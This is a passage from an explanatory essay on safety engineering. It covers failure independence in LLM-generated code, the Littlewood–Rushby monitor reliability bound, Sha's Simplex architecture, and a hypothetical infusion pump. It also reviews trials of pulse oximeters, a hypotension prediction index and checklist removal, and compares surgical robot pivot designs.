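Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models, most of them small or no longer current, on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 27% when one model had written all three. The failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. So a monitor built from the same model as the component it watches would probably share its blind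 spots, especially on unusual inputs, where the monitor matters most.

### Sizewell B and the "possibly perfect" monitor

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor without the other. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software and does much more than shut down the reactor, including testing its own hardware. The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less and doesn't depend on software.

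The original requirement was that the primary system should fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues report that a later study found one in 1,000 tolerable, and the regulator accepted that figure. To be 99% confident that a system meets even this limit, engineers need about 4,600 realistic tests without a failure. By the same arithmetic, one in a million would take 4.6 million tests. To claim such a low figure for the whole plant, engineers have to combine evidence about the two systems, and the covariance makes that difficult.

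Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking whether the simpler system contains any faults at all. An assessor might be fairly sure that a very simple device has none, though nobody could credibly claim that about 100,000 lines of code. They call such a device "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. They leave aside physical breakdowns, which they consider a smaller problem and which engineers understand better.

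The argument carries over to the hospital pump. Call the learned module A and its monitor B. Over some short period, A may set a dangerous dose and B may miss it. A perfect monitor never misses, so if B misses anything, B is imperfect. Therefore:

P(A fails and B misses) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The two sides aren't equal, because an imperfect monitor will usually catch some failures. The calculation gives it no credit for those, which makes the result cautious. The rules of probability then allow the right-hand side to be split in two, with the bar meaning "given that":

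P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

B's developers either left a fault in it or they didn't. That is a fixed fact about the whole program, the same on every demand, and knowing it doesn't help anyone predict whether A will fail in the next minute. So P(A fails | B is imperfect) is just P(A fails), and:

rate of undetected failures ≤ (failure rate of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

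This multiplication is valid. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain a version of it with two urns. One urn holds every demand the system might meet, and the black balls are demands on which A fails. The other holds every program that B's developers might have written, and the black balls are the faulty ones. Drawing a black ball from one urn doesn't change the odds in the other. With two ordinary programs, however, both failures depend on the same ball from the first urn, and a hard demand can make both programs fail.

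The proof treats the two probabilities as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and one estimate can affect the other. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that whoever wrote the requirements for both systems misunderstood the problem. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a term, C, for anything that could defeat both systems together. The chance of failure on a demand is then at most about C + PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessors' estimates for A's failure and B's imperfection. With C at 1 in 100,000, PA at 1 in 1,000 and PB at 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000.

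Improving both systems soon stops helping. If PA and PB both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay at about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim a probability of common-cause failure no lower than that. Companies sometimes want to claim much higher reliability. Zhao and colleagues note that the combined claim for the protection systems of the UK EPR, a later reactor design, was one failure in a billion demands. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, wanted proof that a newly added backup differed from the computer-based systems, and a justification of the revised reliability figures.

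### What it takes to claim perfection

Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a well-verified system, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such a number. The best evidence is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which is practical only for small programs. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, give the example of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, where the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system had hundreds of thousands. They argue that verification gets exponentially harder as programs grow, which is also why they want safety systems to be completely separate from control systems, as Canadian nuclear regulations require.

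Zhao and colleagues found in earlier work that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests need not raise confidence that a program is perfect, because it might have a fault so rare that the tests never trigger it. They suggest aiming instead for "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the system is unlikely to fail in its lifetime. For example, a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year will face about 100 in 50 years. If it fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, it has at least a 99% chance of handling them all.

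Even a perfect monitor protects only against what it checks for. Littlewood and Rushby mention an airliner on which a monitor worked as specified but blanked the pilots' instrument displays in an emergency. They recommend checking properties from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the component's own specification. On the pump, a monitor should therefore check that the patient's pressure stays within safe limits. Checking that the module follows its dosing rule would miss every case in which the rule is wrong.

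### Adding false alarms and shared causes

Littlewood and Rushby include the harm from false alarms in a bound on the total risk, R, per unit of time:

R ≤ c1(M1 + F·P1) + c2(M2 + G·P2)

The first half covers dangerous failures that nobody catches, and the second covers false alarms.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the pump |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | Harm from one undetected failure | A wrong dose that runs on |
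| M1 | Rate of undetected failures from causes that the two parts share | A misplaced pressure sensor that misleads both |
| F | Failure rate of the main part, apart from shared causes | How often the module sets a dangerous dose |
| P1 | Probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss something | A mistake in the monitor's code |
| c2 | Harm from one false alarm | Low pressure after a needless stop |
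| M2 | Rate of false alarms from shared causes | A noisy sensor signal |
| G | Rate of false alarms from the monitor itself, if it is imperfect in this respect | How often faulty code stops the pump |
| P2 | Probability that it is imperfect in this respect | A badly chosen alarm limit in the code |

The monitor has to meet a higher standard for false alarms than for misses. A miss does harm only when the module has also failed, so F, which is already small, reduces the effect of P1. A false alarm can happen at any time, so no similar factor reduces the effect of P2. Littlewood and Rushby think that a P1 of 1 in 1,000 is enough to reduce risk greatly. P2 may have to be as low as 1 in a million unless false alarms do little damage or testing shows that they are rare.

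The bound doesn't count any harm from the monitor correctly stopping a failing module, because Littlewood and Rushby assume that some larger system will take over the lost function. An aircraft with spare equipment can often do that. The omission matters for the pump because a patient on norepinephrine needs a fallback that works within minutes.

### The break-even point for removal

Littlewood and Rushby give no formula for removing the main part. The following counterpart is new here and serves only for comparison:

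R = c1·F′ + L

F′ is the failure rate of what remains after the removal, such as how often a nurse mistypes a fixed dose. L is the benefit lost per unit of time. The formula assumes that a failure does the same harm, c1, in either design.

Harm here is in hours of dangerously low pressure, and rates are per patient-day. The figures are again invented and are separate from those in the earlier table. An undetected wrong dose is as bad as 100 hours of low pressure, so c1 = 100. The module fails once in 1,000 patient-days (F = 0.001), shared causes add one undetected failure in 100,000 (M1 = 0.00001), and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect (P1 = 0.01). False alarms add 0.001 hours of harm per patient-day, equivalent to one needless stop in 1,000 patient-days, counted as one hour of harm. Without the module, the pump fails once in 100,000 patient-days (F′ = 0.00001).

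No monitor: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1

Simple monitor: 100 × (0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.003

Removal: 100 × 0.00001 + L = 0.001 + L

Removal is therefore better than the simple monitor only if L is below 0.002 hours (about seven seconds) of dangerously low pressure per patient per day. Even then, removal might be worse, because 0.003 is an upper limit for the monitored pump and the true figure may be lower.

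Nobody can claim that a large neural network is perfect, so for a learned monitor P1 is effectively 1, and the bound shows no benefit from the monitor. Its benefit has to be estimated from measured performance, as it is for the classifiers that screen language models. If the monitor misses 20% of the module's failures, including those from shared causes, and has the same false alarms, the risk is 100 × 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.001 = 0.021. The threshold for removal rises to 0.02, or 72 seconds a day.

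| Design it is compared with | Risk of that design | Removal wins if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| Module without a monitor | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Module with a learned monitor | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| Module with a simple, verified monitor | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The 20% has to be the share of the module's failures that the monitor misses. A test on ordinary cases, or on failures that engineers made up, could give a much lower miss rate than the monitor would have in use, because patients who confuse the module may also confuse the monitor, making the two components' failures covary.

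Some evidence about L comes from Felippe and colleagues, who report a gap in low-pressure time of at least 10 percentage points, or 2.4 hours a day, between manual and automatic control. Even if only 1% of that time were dangerous, L would be 0.024. Removal would then have a risk of 0.025, higher than either monitored pump but much lower than the module alone.

The ranking also depends on how bad the worst failure is. If c1 were 100,000 instead of 100, the simple monitor's risk could be as high as 2.001 and removal's would be 1.024, so removal could be the safer choice. At that scale, the ranking depends almost entirely on how many dangerous failures each design lets through, rather than on false alarms or lost benefit. With these figures, the monitored pump could let through twice as many as the pump without the module. The case for removal is therefore strongest where a single failure would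 be catastrophic and what remains after the removal is very reliable. If nurses made more dangerous errors than the monitor let through, raising c1 would favour the monitor.

False alarms have a break-even point too. If each needless stop caused an hour of low pressure, one every ten patient-days would add 0.1 hours per patient-day, which is as much harm as the unmonitored module does. If every correct stop also caused an hour of low pressure, the simple monitor's risk would rise from 0.003 to about 0.004.

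Shared causes deserve more attention than the monitor's code in this example. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would lower the risk only from 0.003 to about 0.002. If shared causes became ten times as common, for instance because both parts relied on a sensor that staff often misplaced, the risk would quadruple to 0.012.

### Simplex: keeping a simple controller in reserve

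Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a design that keeps the complex component without relying on it for safety. In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by. A switch selects which controller is active.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list using either a fast method that is too complicated to verify or a slow one that is easy to verify. The computer lets the fast method rearrange the items, but not add or delete any, and then quickly checks that they are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast method takes too long, the slow method sorts the list. The list always comes out sorted, whatever mistakes the fast method contains.

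A controller is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's switch checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the system carries out the command. If it might not be able to, the switch rejects the command. Otherwise the switch lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.

The switch therefore has to act well before the system reaches a dangerous state. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, compare this to braking a car before a wall. Engineers first identify all the safe states. Within that set they look for a smaller one, the recovery region, from which the simple controller can always bring the system back without leaving the safe states. The switch acts at the edge of the recovery region. Suppose a patient's pressure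 must not go below 60, can fall by 5 points a minute, and takes two minutes to respond to a change of dose. The fallback then has to take over at 70 or higher.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch, the simple part always runs on time, and the simple part keeps working through every fault the designers have assumed possible. On the pump, the first property rules out running the module and the switch as one program in which the module could overwrite the switch's limits. The switch also needs a trustworthy reading of the patient's pressure, so a misplaced sensor can defeat Simplex as easily as it defeats an ordinary monitor.

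The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while the secondary one is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Sha also had an economic argument against relying on several complex versions. In his model, a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort put into it. With C at 1 and E at 10, a single program is about 90% reliable. If three teams split the same effort and their programs vote, reliability drops to about 83%, even if their failures are independent. Coding agents have weakened this argument by reducing the effort needed to produce extra versions, but they haven't removed the shared mistakes that Ron and colleagues found.

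A Simplex pump, like any monitored pump with a fallback, loses the module's benefit only while the fallback is running. The loss may be disproportionately large for the time spent on the fallback, because the pump will tend to switch to it when a patient is unstable, which is when fixed dosing works worst.

Finding the recovery region is the difficult part for a pump. Sha's method of calculating it suits systems that engineers can describe, at least piece by piece, with linear equations. Foo notes that chemical plants often lack a precise model, so engineers may have to find the region by experiment. Doctors can't push patients towards dangerous pressures to find out which pressures a fixed dose will bring them back from, and the answer differs from one patient to the next. A cautious hospital would define the region narrowly, and the pump would then switch to fixed dosing more often. If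 the pump spent most of the day on fixed dosing, patients would benefit little more from the module than if the hospital had removed it.

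## Randomised trials of adding and removing checks

Calculations like these need figures for misses, false alarms and lost benefit, which few hospitals or companies have. Randomised trials avoid the need for these figures by measuring outcomes directly. Researchers assign patients or workplaces to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance apart from the change being tested. Several trials have added a monitor to an operating theatre, and at least one has removed checklists from shops. None of them compared removing a hazardous component with monitoring it, although a trial of blood-pressure drugs comes fairly close.

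### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Anaesthesia can weaken a patient's breathing, and a low reading warns staff before the lack of oxygen does damage. In *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (2014), Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues reviewed trials of the device for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found five trials, with 22,992 patients in all, but the trials differed too much to combine statistically.

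One Danish trial supplied 20,802 of those patients. For planned operations, its researchers drew lots to decide which operating theatres would use oximeters, and for emergencies they drew envelopes. Staff monitored patients in the oximeter group from their arrival in the theatre until they left the recovery room.

| Danish trial | With oximeter | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
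| Left the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly due to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |

Low oxygen was recorded more often with oximeters (first row) because staff without them had to rely on watching the patient and on blood tests, and evidently missed most cases. Two smaller trials avoided this problem by putting oximeters on everyone and hiding the control group's readings from staff. In one, 7 of 15 control patients had drops in oxygen that nobody noticed, compared with none of the patients whose readings staff could see. In the other, low oxygen in the recovery room was 1.5 to 3 times as common when the readings were hidden. So the monitors detected low oxygen, staff responded, and patients' oxygen levels improved, but their complications did not.

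How much that result rules out depends on the trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The Danish trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, so it probably didn't miss a large benefit of that kind. But it was too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia. It had seven deaths possibly caused by anaesthesia, or about one in 3,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, a trial would need about 141,000 patients in each group, which would make it more than 13 times the size of the Danish one. The difference between three deaths in one group and four in the other is compatible with anything from an 80% reduction to a tripling.

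A benefit to a few patients can also be hard to detect when most would have been fine anyway. Another of the five trials followed 1,219 patients after heart or chest surgery. Similar numbers returned to intensive care with continuous oximetry (40) and without it (53), and 14 patients died in each group. But only 8 monitored patients returned because of lung problems, compared with 27 of the others. Returns for other reasons were slightly more common with monitoring. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the oximeter may have made nurses more vigilant in general, which could have helped those patients or merely led to unnecessary transfers.

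Anaesthetists kept using the oximeter anyway. In a survey during the Danish trial, 18% of them said it had helped them avoid a serious event or complication at least once, and 80% felt more secure with it. Reviewers of past legal claims over breathing problems under anaesthesia had judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the injuries. Neither the survey nor the claims review had a control group. An anaesthetist who sees a low reading and turns up the oxygen can't know whether the patient would otherwise have come to harm.

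Still, keeping the oximeter was a reasonable decision. The trials couldn't rule out a large effect on rare deaths, and an oximeter's false alarms do little damage because it only provides information and, unlike the monitor on the hospital pump, can't stop anything. The observed drawbacks were modest. More patients received oxygen or naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, and those who got naloxone stayed longer in recovery. Many anaesthetists in rich countries now refuse to work without an oximeter, and Pedersen and colleagues found no randomised trial published after 2006.

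Nearly all the data came from Denmark, where standards of anaesthesia are high, so the trials measured the benefit of adding a device when a trained person is already watching the patient. Pedersen and colleagues think the device might help more in hospitals that offer less care. They also point out that nobody knows whether it protects patients from a negligent anaesthetist.

### Software that predicts low blood pressure

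Unlike the oximeter, which reports a problem that already exists, a monitor sold by the medical-device company Edwards Lifesciences tries to predict one. Its Hypotension Prediction Index is a learned model that uses the shape of the arterial pressure wave to score the risk that a patient's mean arterial pressure will soon fall below 65 mmHg. Patients who spend longer below that level during surgery have more kidney and heart damage afterwards, so preventing these drops in pressure seemed likely to prevent the damage.

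The newest large trial found no such benefit. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, studied 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. In one group, anaesthetists followed a set protocol of fluids and drugs when the index was above 80. In the other, they gave their usual care. Moderate or severe kidney injury affected 6.1% of patients in the index group and 7.0% in the usual-care group. Complications of any kind affected 31.9% and 29.7% respectively. Five patients in the index group and four in the usual-care group died within 30 days.

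These figures don't exclude a useful effect. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of kidney injury, from 10% to 5%. Their results are compatible with a reduction of almost half or an increase of about half. A trial would need roughly 12,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a reduction of the size observed, from 7.0% to 6.1%.

A bigger gap is that the trial didn't assess blood pressure during the operations or record how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol. It therefore can't show whether the index failed to prevent low pressure in these hospitals or prevented it without protecting anyone's kidneys.

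Smaller trials did measure blood pressure. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis with the same lead author, pooled eight trials of abdominal surgery with 1,534 patients, including the 917. In the seven smaller trials, management guided by the index cut the time patients spent below 65 mmHg by about 20 minutes per operation, with a plausible range of 8 to 33. The four trials with data on kidney injury, covering 1,310 patients, showed no clear effect on it or on complications, deaths or length of stay.

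The favourable blood-pressure results come from 617 patients, none of whom were among the 917 who provide most of the evidence on outcomes. The pressure results are also weaker evidence, because the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index and may have treated them more attentively. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, a review of such systems, lists Edwards as the funder of several trials, including two of the seven. The company had no part in running or analysing the 917-patient trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial* lists the company's own multicentre trial as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled.

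*Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 lung-surgery patients in which those monitored with the index had fewer and shorter spells of low blood pressure. But 5 of 75 had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 under standard care. These numbers are far too small to suggest harm, but there is no sign of protection either.

The index did better in a trial of 100 women having planned caesareans under spinal anaesthesia. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* gives the result as a time-weighted average, which combines how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg with how long it stayed there. For example, ten minutes at 60 mmHg in a 100-minute operation gives an average of 0.5 mmHg. The typical figure was 0.24 mmHg with the index and 1.67 mmHg without it. Women in the index group also had less nausea and vomiting, which is a real benefit, though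 a smaller one than preventing kidney damage.

### Why better pressure may not mean better outcomes

The problem could be the model itself. The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* describes a dispute over whether Edwards validated the index properly and whether its score merely follows changes in arterial pressure. If the score only follows pressure, an ordinary alarm set a little above 65 mmHg might work as well.

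But two large trials suggest that a better predictor wouldn't have helped much. In PRETREAT, published as *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery*, anaesthetists aimed for a mean blood pressure of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg depending on each patient's predicted risk of low pressure. The comparison group received usual care, which generally meant staying above 65. The trial's main outcome was disability after six months. In IMPROVE-multi, 15 German centres tailored pressure management to each of 1,142 patients having major abdominal surgery. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025), neither approach improved outcomes. Both trials tested the treatment that a warning is meant to trigger, and an earlier warning can't help if that treatment doesn't work.

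Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) offer some reasons in *Beyond the numbers*. Low pressure may be mainly a sign that a patient is frail or that the operation is difficult, either of which may harm the kidneys whatever the pressure is. Blood flow through a kidney also depends on the pressure in the veins that drain it, which abdominal surgery can raise. Drugs that raise blood pressure can also change blood flow within the kidney, which may undo some of the benefit of the higher pressure. In the 917-patient trial, 89.1% of patients with the index received such drugs, compared with 76.9% of the others.

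This affects the hospital pump calculation, which measured harm in hours of dangerously low blood pressure. If 20 fewer minutes of low blood pressure during an operation makes no detectable difference, counting hours may overstate the benefit lost by removing the pump's learned module. This inference is limited because most patients in these trials dipped only briefly below a threshold, with an anaesthetist beside them, whereas a patient in intensive care may depend on norepinephrine all day.

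### Leaving out one cause of low pressure

Doctors can also prevent low blood pressure by removing a cause. Many older people take ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two families of drugs that lower blood pressure, and the effect can last into surgery. HealthDay's *Seniors With Hypertension Benefit From Pausing ACE Inhibitors, ARBs* (2026) summarises a Chinese trial of 2,036 patients aged 60 to 80. On the morning of surgery, half received their usual drug and half received a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who had received which.

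Low blood pressure around the time of surgery affected 45.5% of patients who took the drug and 31.2% of those who skipped it. Skipping it also reduced the share who needed another drug to raise their blood pressure, from 41.1% to 28.5%. With the prediction index, anaesthetists gave such drugs to more patients, because a monitor prevents low pressure by prompting treatment, whereas removing a cause reduces the need for treatment.

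However, complications and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, and the average spell of low pressure was only 1.3 minutes shorter. The trial therefore doesn't show that removal works better than monitoring. Its patients and operations also differed from those in the trials of the index, and skipping one dose is a small removal. The anaesthetic, which also lowers blood pressure, could not be removed. Skipping the dose caused no visible harm, but doctors couldn't assume that stopping the drug permanently would be harmless too.

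### The bakery chain that dropped two checklists

Checklists are safeguards that people operate by hand. They prompt workers to carry out a step and leave a record that managers can inspect. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a company removes some of its checklists. They believe theirs is the first large randomised trial of removing checklists, or monitoring of any kind, at work.

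The company was a German bakery chain with 145 shops and 22 in-store checklists. Researchers asked managers and workers how long each list took and whether it helped. Workers estimated the total at more than five hours a week, and shop managers at more than eight. Among the lists the company was willing to change, two stood out as slow and of little use. Staff signed the operational checklist every day to confirm, for example, that they had made eye contact with customers and smiled. They used the daily protocol to record the cash in each till, what had sold out, computer problems and messages for the next shift. Head office seldom looked at the completed forms, though it could dismiss someone for not filling them in.

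In April 2021 the chain dropped both lists in a randomly chosen half of its shops. Over the next ten months, sales in those shops were 2.7% higher than in the others. If the change had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the average result is only suggestive. Trained workers became 35% less likely to leave, and four managers quit in the shops without the lists, compared with ten in the shops that kept them. Untrained workers became 20% more likely to leave, perhaps because they had valued the structure.

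Before the draw, fifteen regional managers predicted where the change would work. Sales rose by about 5% in the shops they picked and didn't rise in the rest. The managers evidently knew something about their shops beyond what could be learned from staff numbers and length of service.

The time saved doesn't seem to explain the gain. Sales rose about as much in quiet hours as in busy ones, and workers reported more trust between themselves and head office. *When Checklists Backfire*, a summary from RFBerlin, the institute that published the paper, reports that trust rose from 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The chief operating officer had announced the change in a message saying that the company trusted its staff, so part of the effect may come from the message, although sales were still higher six to ten months later.

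The trial's main outcomes were sales and staff turnover, neither of which measures injuries. The nearest thing to a safety check was a search of customers' one-star reviews for serious complaints such as food poisoning, which found no increase. Scores from undercover shoppers didn't fall, and losses from waste and theft didn't rise. These measures are decent tests of whether the bread was still good, but all of them could easily miss a rare accident with an oven.

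Friebel and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula:

gain from removing a checklist = c + θ − mpk

Here c is the cost of the time the checklist takes, θ is its indirect cost, such as resentment, p is the probability that a problem occurs and would otherwise go unsolved, m is the probability that the checklist catches it, and k is the cost of the problem. Suppose a checklist costs a shop €10 a day in time and morale, a problem occurs one day in ten, and the checklist catches half of them. Removing the checklist is worthwhile unless a typical problem costs more than €200.

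Most problems in a bakery cost less than that, but in an operating theatre k can be someone's life, so a list that catches one fatal mistake in thousands of operations may be well worth the time. Resentment probably varies with the stakes too. Friebel and colleagues suggest that pilots accept checklists because they know how serious a mistake could be. Hospitals can use their result to think about which checks to drop, but it gives them no reason to expect the same gains.

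### Supermarkets without the company's safety rules

A project at Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, did count injuries. Oberg's *The Woolworths Project* describes a year-long trial that began in 30 Queensland stores in September 2015. Ten stores carried on as before. Ten dropped every safety procedure that the law didn't require. The last ten did the same, but also sent their leaders to three workshops on managing safety for themselves and got help making the change.

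The stores mostly dropped paperwork. Head office had been sending each store a monthly "safety pack" of department checklists, discussion topics and legal requirements, and 19 of the 20 stores that could stop using it did. Staff in those stores rated their managers as better at empowering people and building skills.

Lost-time injuries, normally those that keep someone off work, fell significantly from the year before in the stores that had both dropped the rules and attended the workshops (p = 0.03). Oberg reports no such fall in the stores that only dropped the rules, so the workshops could account for the whole improvement. On this evidence, removing the company's own procedures didn't cause an obvious rise in injuries, but the results don't show that it made stores safer.

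The evidence for even this modest finding is weak. Ten stores per group is a small sample for comparing injury counts, and Oberg doesn't say that the researchers assigned stores at random. Both Sunnybank stores were in the comparison group and both Browns Plains stores were in the workshop group, which looks more like allocation by district. Staff might also have reported fewer injuries once head office required less paperwork, though Oberg saw no noticeable sign of this. Woolworths paid for Oberg's scholarship, and the main supervisor was Sidney Dekker, a well-known critic of safety bureaucracy whose talk to the company had prompted the project.

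Some of the stores also got repairs and equipment faster once they controlled safety themselves. One had identified its badly made box cutters as a serious hazard and was able to try different knives. This changed the hazardous component itself and may have prevented more finger injuries than any change to the forms, but Oberg didn't measure its effect separately.

### Why checks pile up

The bakery's operational checklist had grown longer over the years, possibly because managers added an item whenever something went wrong. In 2018, Drew Rae, one of Oberg's supervisors, and co-authors called this pattern "safety clutter", which is work that people do in the name of safety but that doesn't make the job safer.

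In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues summarise the three ways Rae and co-authors think such clutter builds up. Organisations duplicate checks that serve the same purpose. They apply rules outside the setting that needed them, such as making office staff follow the procedures for high-risk fieldwork. They also specify simple precautions in so much detail that the precautions turn into paperwork. It is easier to add a task than to remove one. An accident or an outside inspection also often prompts a new check, while hardly anything prompts a company to look for one it could drop.

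There may also be a psychological reason. Friebel and colleagues cite Adams and co-authors (2021), who argue that people systematically overlook changes that take something away. They add that this may be because people are naturally inclined to look for new things, or because it is easier to take credit for an addition. If that is right, it affects designers as much as managers. An engineer worried about the hospital pump's learned module may think of a monitor at once and never ask whether the pump needs the module. Kletz made a similar complaint about the designers of chemical plants.

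People often overlook removal, but that doesn't make it the better choice in any given case. Raheemy and colleagues, who ran focus groups with construction safety specialists and observed 11 building sites, think clutter draws attention away from the controls that prevent deaths. But they acknowledge that researchers haven't yet established that it causes serious injuries, and they warn that removing too much may weaken something protective. Much of the clutter they describe consists of useful checks that someone has made too long, too hard to find or irrelevant to the job at hand, and the remedy may be to redesign them.

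The bakery's managers had a fairly safe way to find out which checks were useful. They asked the people who used the lists, tried removing the lists in half the shops, and watched the results for ten months. They then abolished the operational checklist everywhere and brought back the daily protocol, which some staff had found useful for handing over between shifts. A hospital could use the same method for a form that mostly wastes time. The method would be much less informative for a check against a rare fatal error, because even the 20,802 patients in the Danish trial were too few to show whether oximeters prevented deaths from anaesthesia.

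## Surgical robots and AI-guided surgery in use

Operating records can show accidents that were too rare for the Danish oximeter trial to measure. Between 2000 and 2013, American surgeons performed about 1.75 million operations with robots, and the FDA collected reports of problems. Surgical robots are also worth studying because some makers restrict the robot's arm mechanically, while others rely on software and checks to address the same hazard.

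### Keeping the pivot at the incision

In keyhole surgery, surgeons work through a few small cuts. Each cut holds a narrow tube, and a long instrument passes through the tube. The instrument can tilt in two directions, turn about its own axis and slide in and out. It must pivot at the incision, as an oar pivots on the side of a boat, because moving sideways there would stretch or damage the tissue. Engineers call this pivot point the remote centre of motion. It is "remote" because the robot has no joint there and holds the instrument from a distance.

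Suppose a robot grips the instrument 25 cm above the skin, and the surgeon wants to tilt it by 10 degrees. The grip has to swing about 4 cm to one side while tilting 10 degrees. If it swings without tilting, the instrument pushes the edge of the incision about 4 cm sideways.

A mechanical linkage can keep a surgical robot's motors from pushing the instrument sideways at its pivot point. The best-known surgical robot, da Vinci, uses a parallelogram, a set of bars that stay parallel as they move, so that the instrument always tilts about the same point. *The Problem Solvers*, an article by da Vinci's maker, Intuitive, describes a version that does this with metal belts and pulleys. A software fault could still tilt the instrument too far or at the wrong moment. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers are expected to consider building restrictions like this into the design before they add protective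 measures.

The alternative is to calculate the pivot in software. *Kinematic and Ergonomic Design of a Robotic Arm for Precision Laparoscopic Surgery* (Hao, Lu and Chan, 2025) describes a seven-joint arm whose controller continuously calculates the joint angles that keep one point on the instrument still. *State of the art in movement around a remote point* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that such an arm needs more joints than the pivoting motion itself requires. The extra joints make the arm physically able to push sideways, and only a correct calculation prevents it from doing so. As on the Therac-25, software has to prevent something that hardware could have made impossible.

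The calculation depends on accurate sensors. Hao and colleagues' arm reaches about 70 cm, so an error of one degree at the shoulder would move the far end by about 1.2 cm. The sensors measure each joint to within a hundredth of a degree, and the team adjusted the software until the pivot moved by less than 1 mm.

François Pierrot, a French robotics researcher, recommends adding several checks in a set of lecture slides, *A Few Guidelines for the Design of Surgical Robot Arms*. Each joint can have two position sensors, and the controller can run a separate safety process that takes priority when it detects an error. A mistake in the program that uses both readings would still be a common-cause failure.

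Pierrot also prefers physical limits where practical. He considers it better to choose motors only as powerful as the task needs than to rely on software limits alone. AESOP, an early robot that held the surgeon's camera, had a magnetic collar that released the camera if the force became too great, without needing software to detect the danger.

### What the linkage costs

A linkage holds the pivot still in space, which removes the hazard of a miscalculated pivot, but the pivot can still be misplaced because staff have to line it up with the incision. If they set it 2 cm too high, a tilt of 10 degrees moves the instrument about 3.5 mm sideways at the skin. Zhang and colleagues point out that breathing and other patient movements can also shift the incision during an operation.

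Zeus, an early rival to da Vinci, did not need precise placement. Two of its joints had no motors and turned freely, so the tube in the incision guided the instrument. This design is simple, but the tube can guide the instrument only by pressing on it, and the body wall has to hold the tube in place.

The linkage also makes the arm bulky. *New remote centre of motion mechanism for robot-assisted minimally invasive surgery* (2018) explains that the bars of a parallelogram come closer together as it tilts, so designers have to mount them far apart to keep them from overlapping. The added bulk makes the arm more likely to hit the robot's other arms. An arm with spare joints can move its elbow out of the way while the instrument stays where it is. Even one of Intuitive's patents, *Softwarekonfigurierbare Freiheitsgrade eines Manipulators* (European Patent Office, 2021), says a hospital might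 sometimes want to swap a parallelogram arm for one that uses software to hold the pivot.

In 2018, engineers wrote that commercial robots rarely used software pivots because it was hard to guarantee safety if the electronics or power failed. Several companies have since chosen them. dVRK's *Related systems*, a list kept at Johns Hopkins University that carries a warning that it may be out of date, reports software pivots for Versius, Senhance, Hinotori, Bitrack and Ottava, and mechanical ones for Hugo and Mantra.

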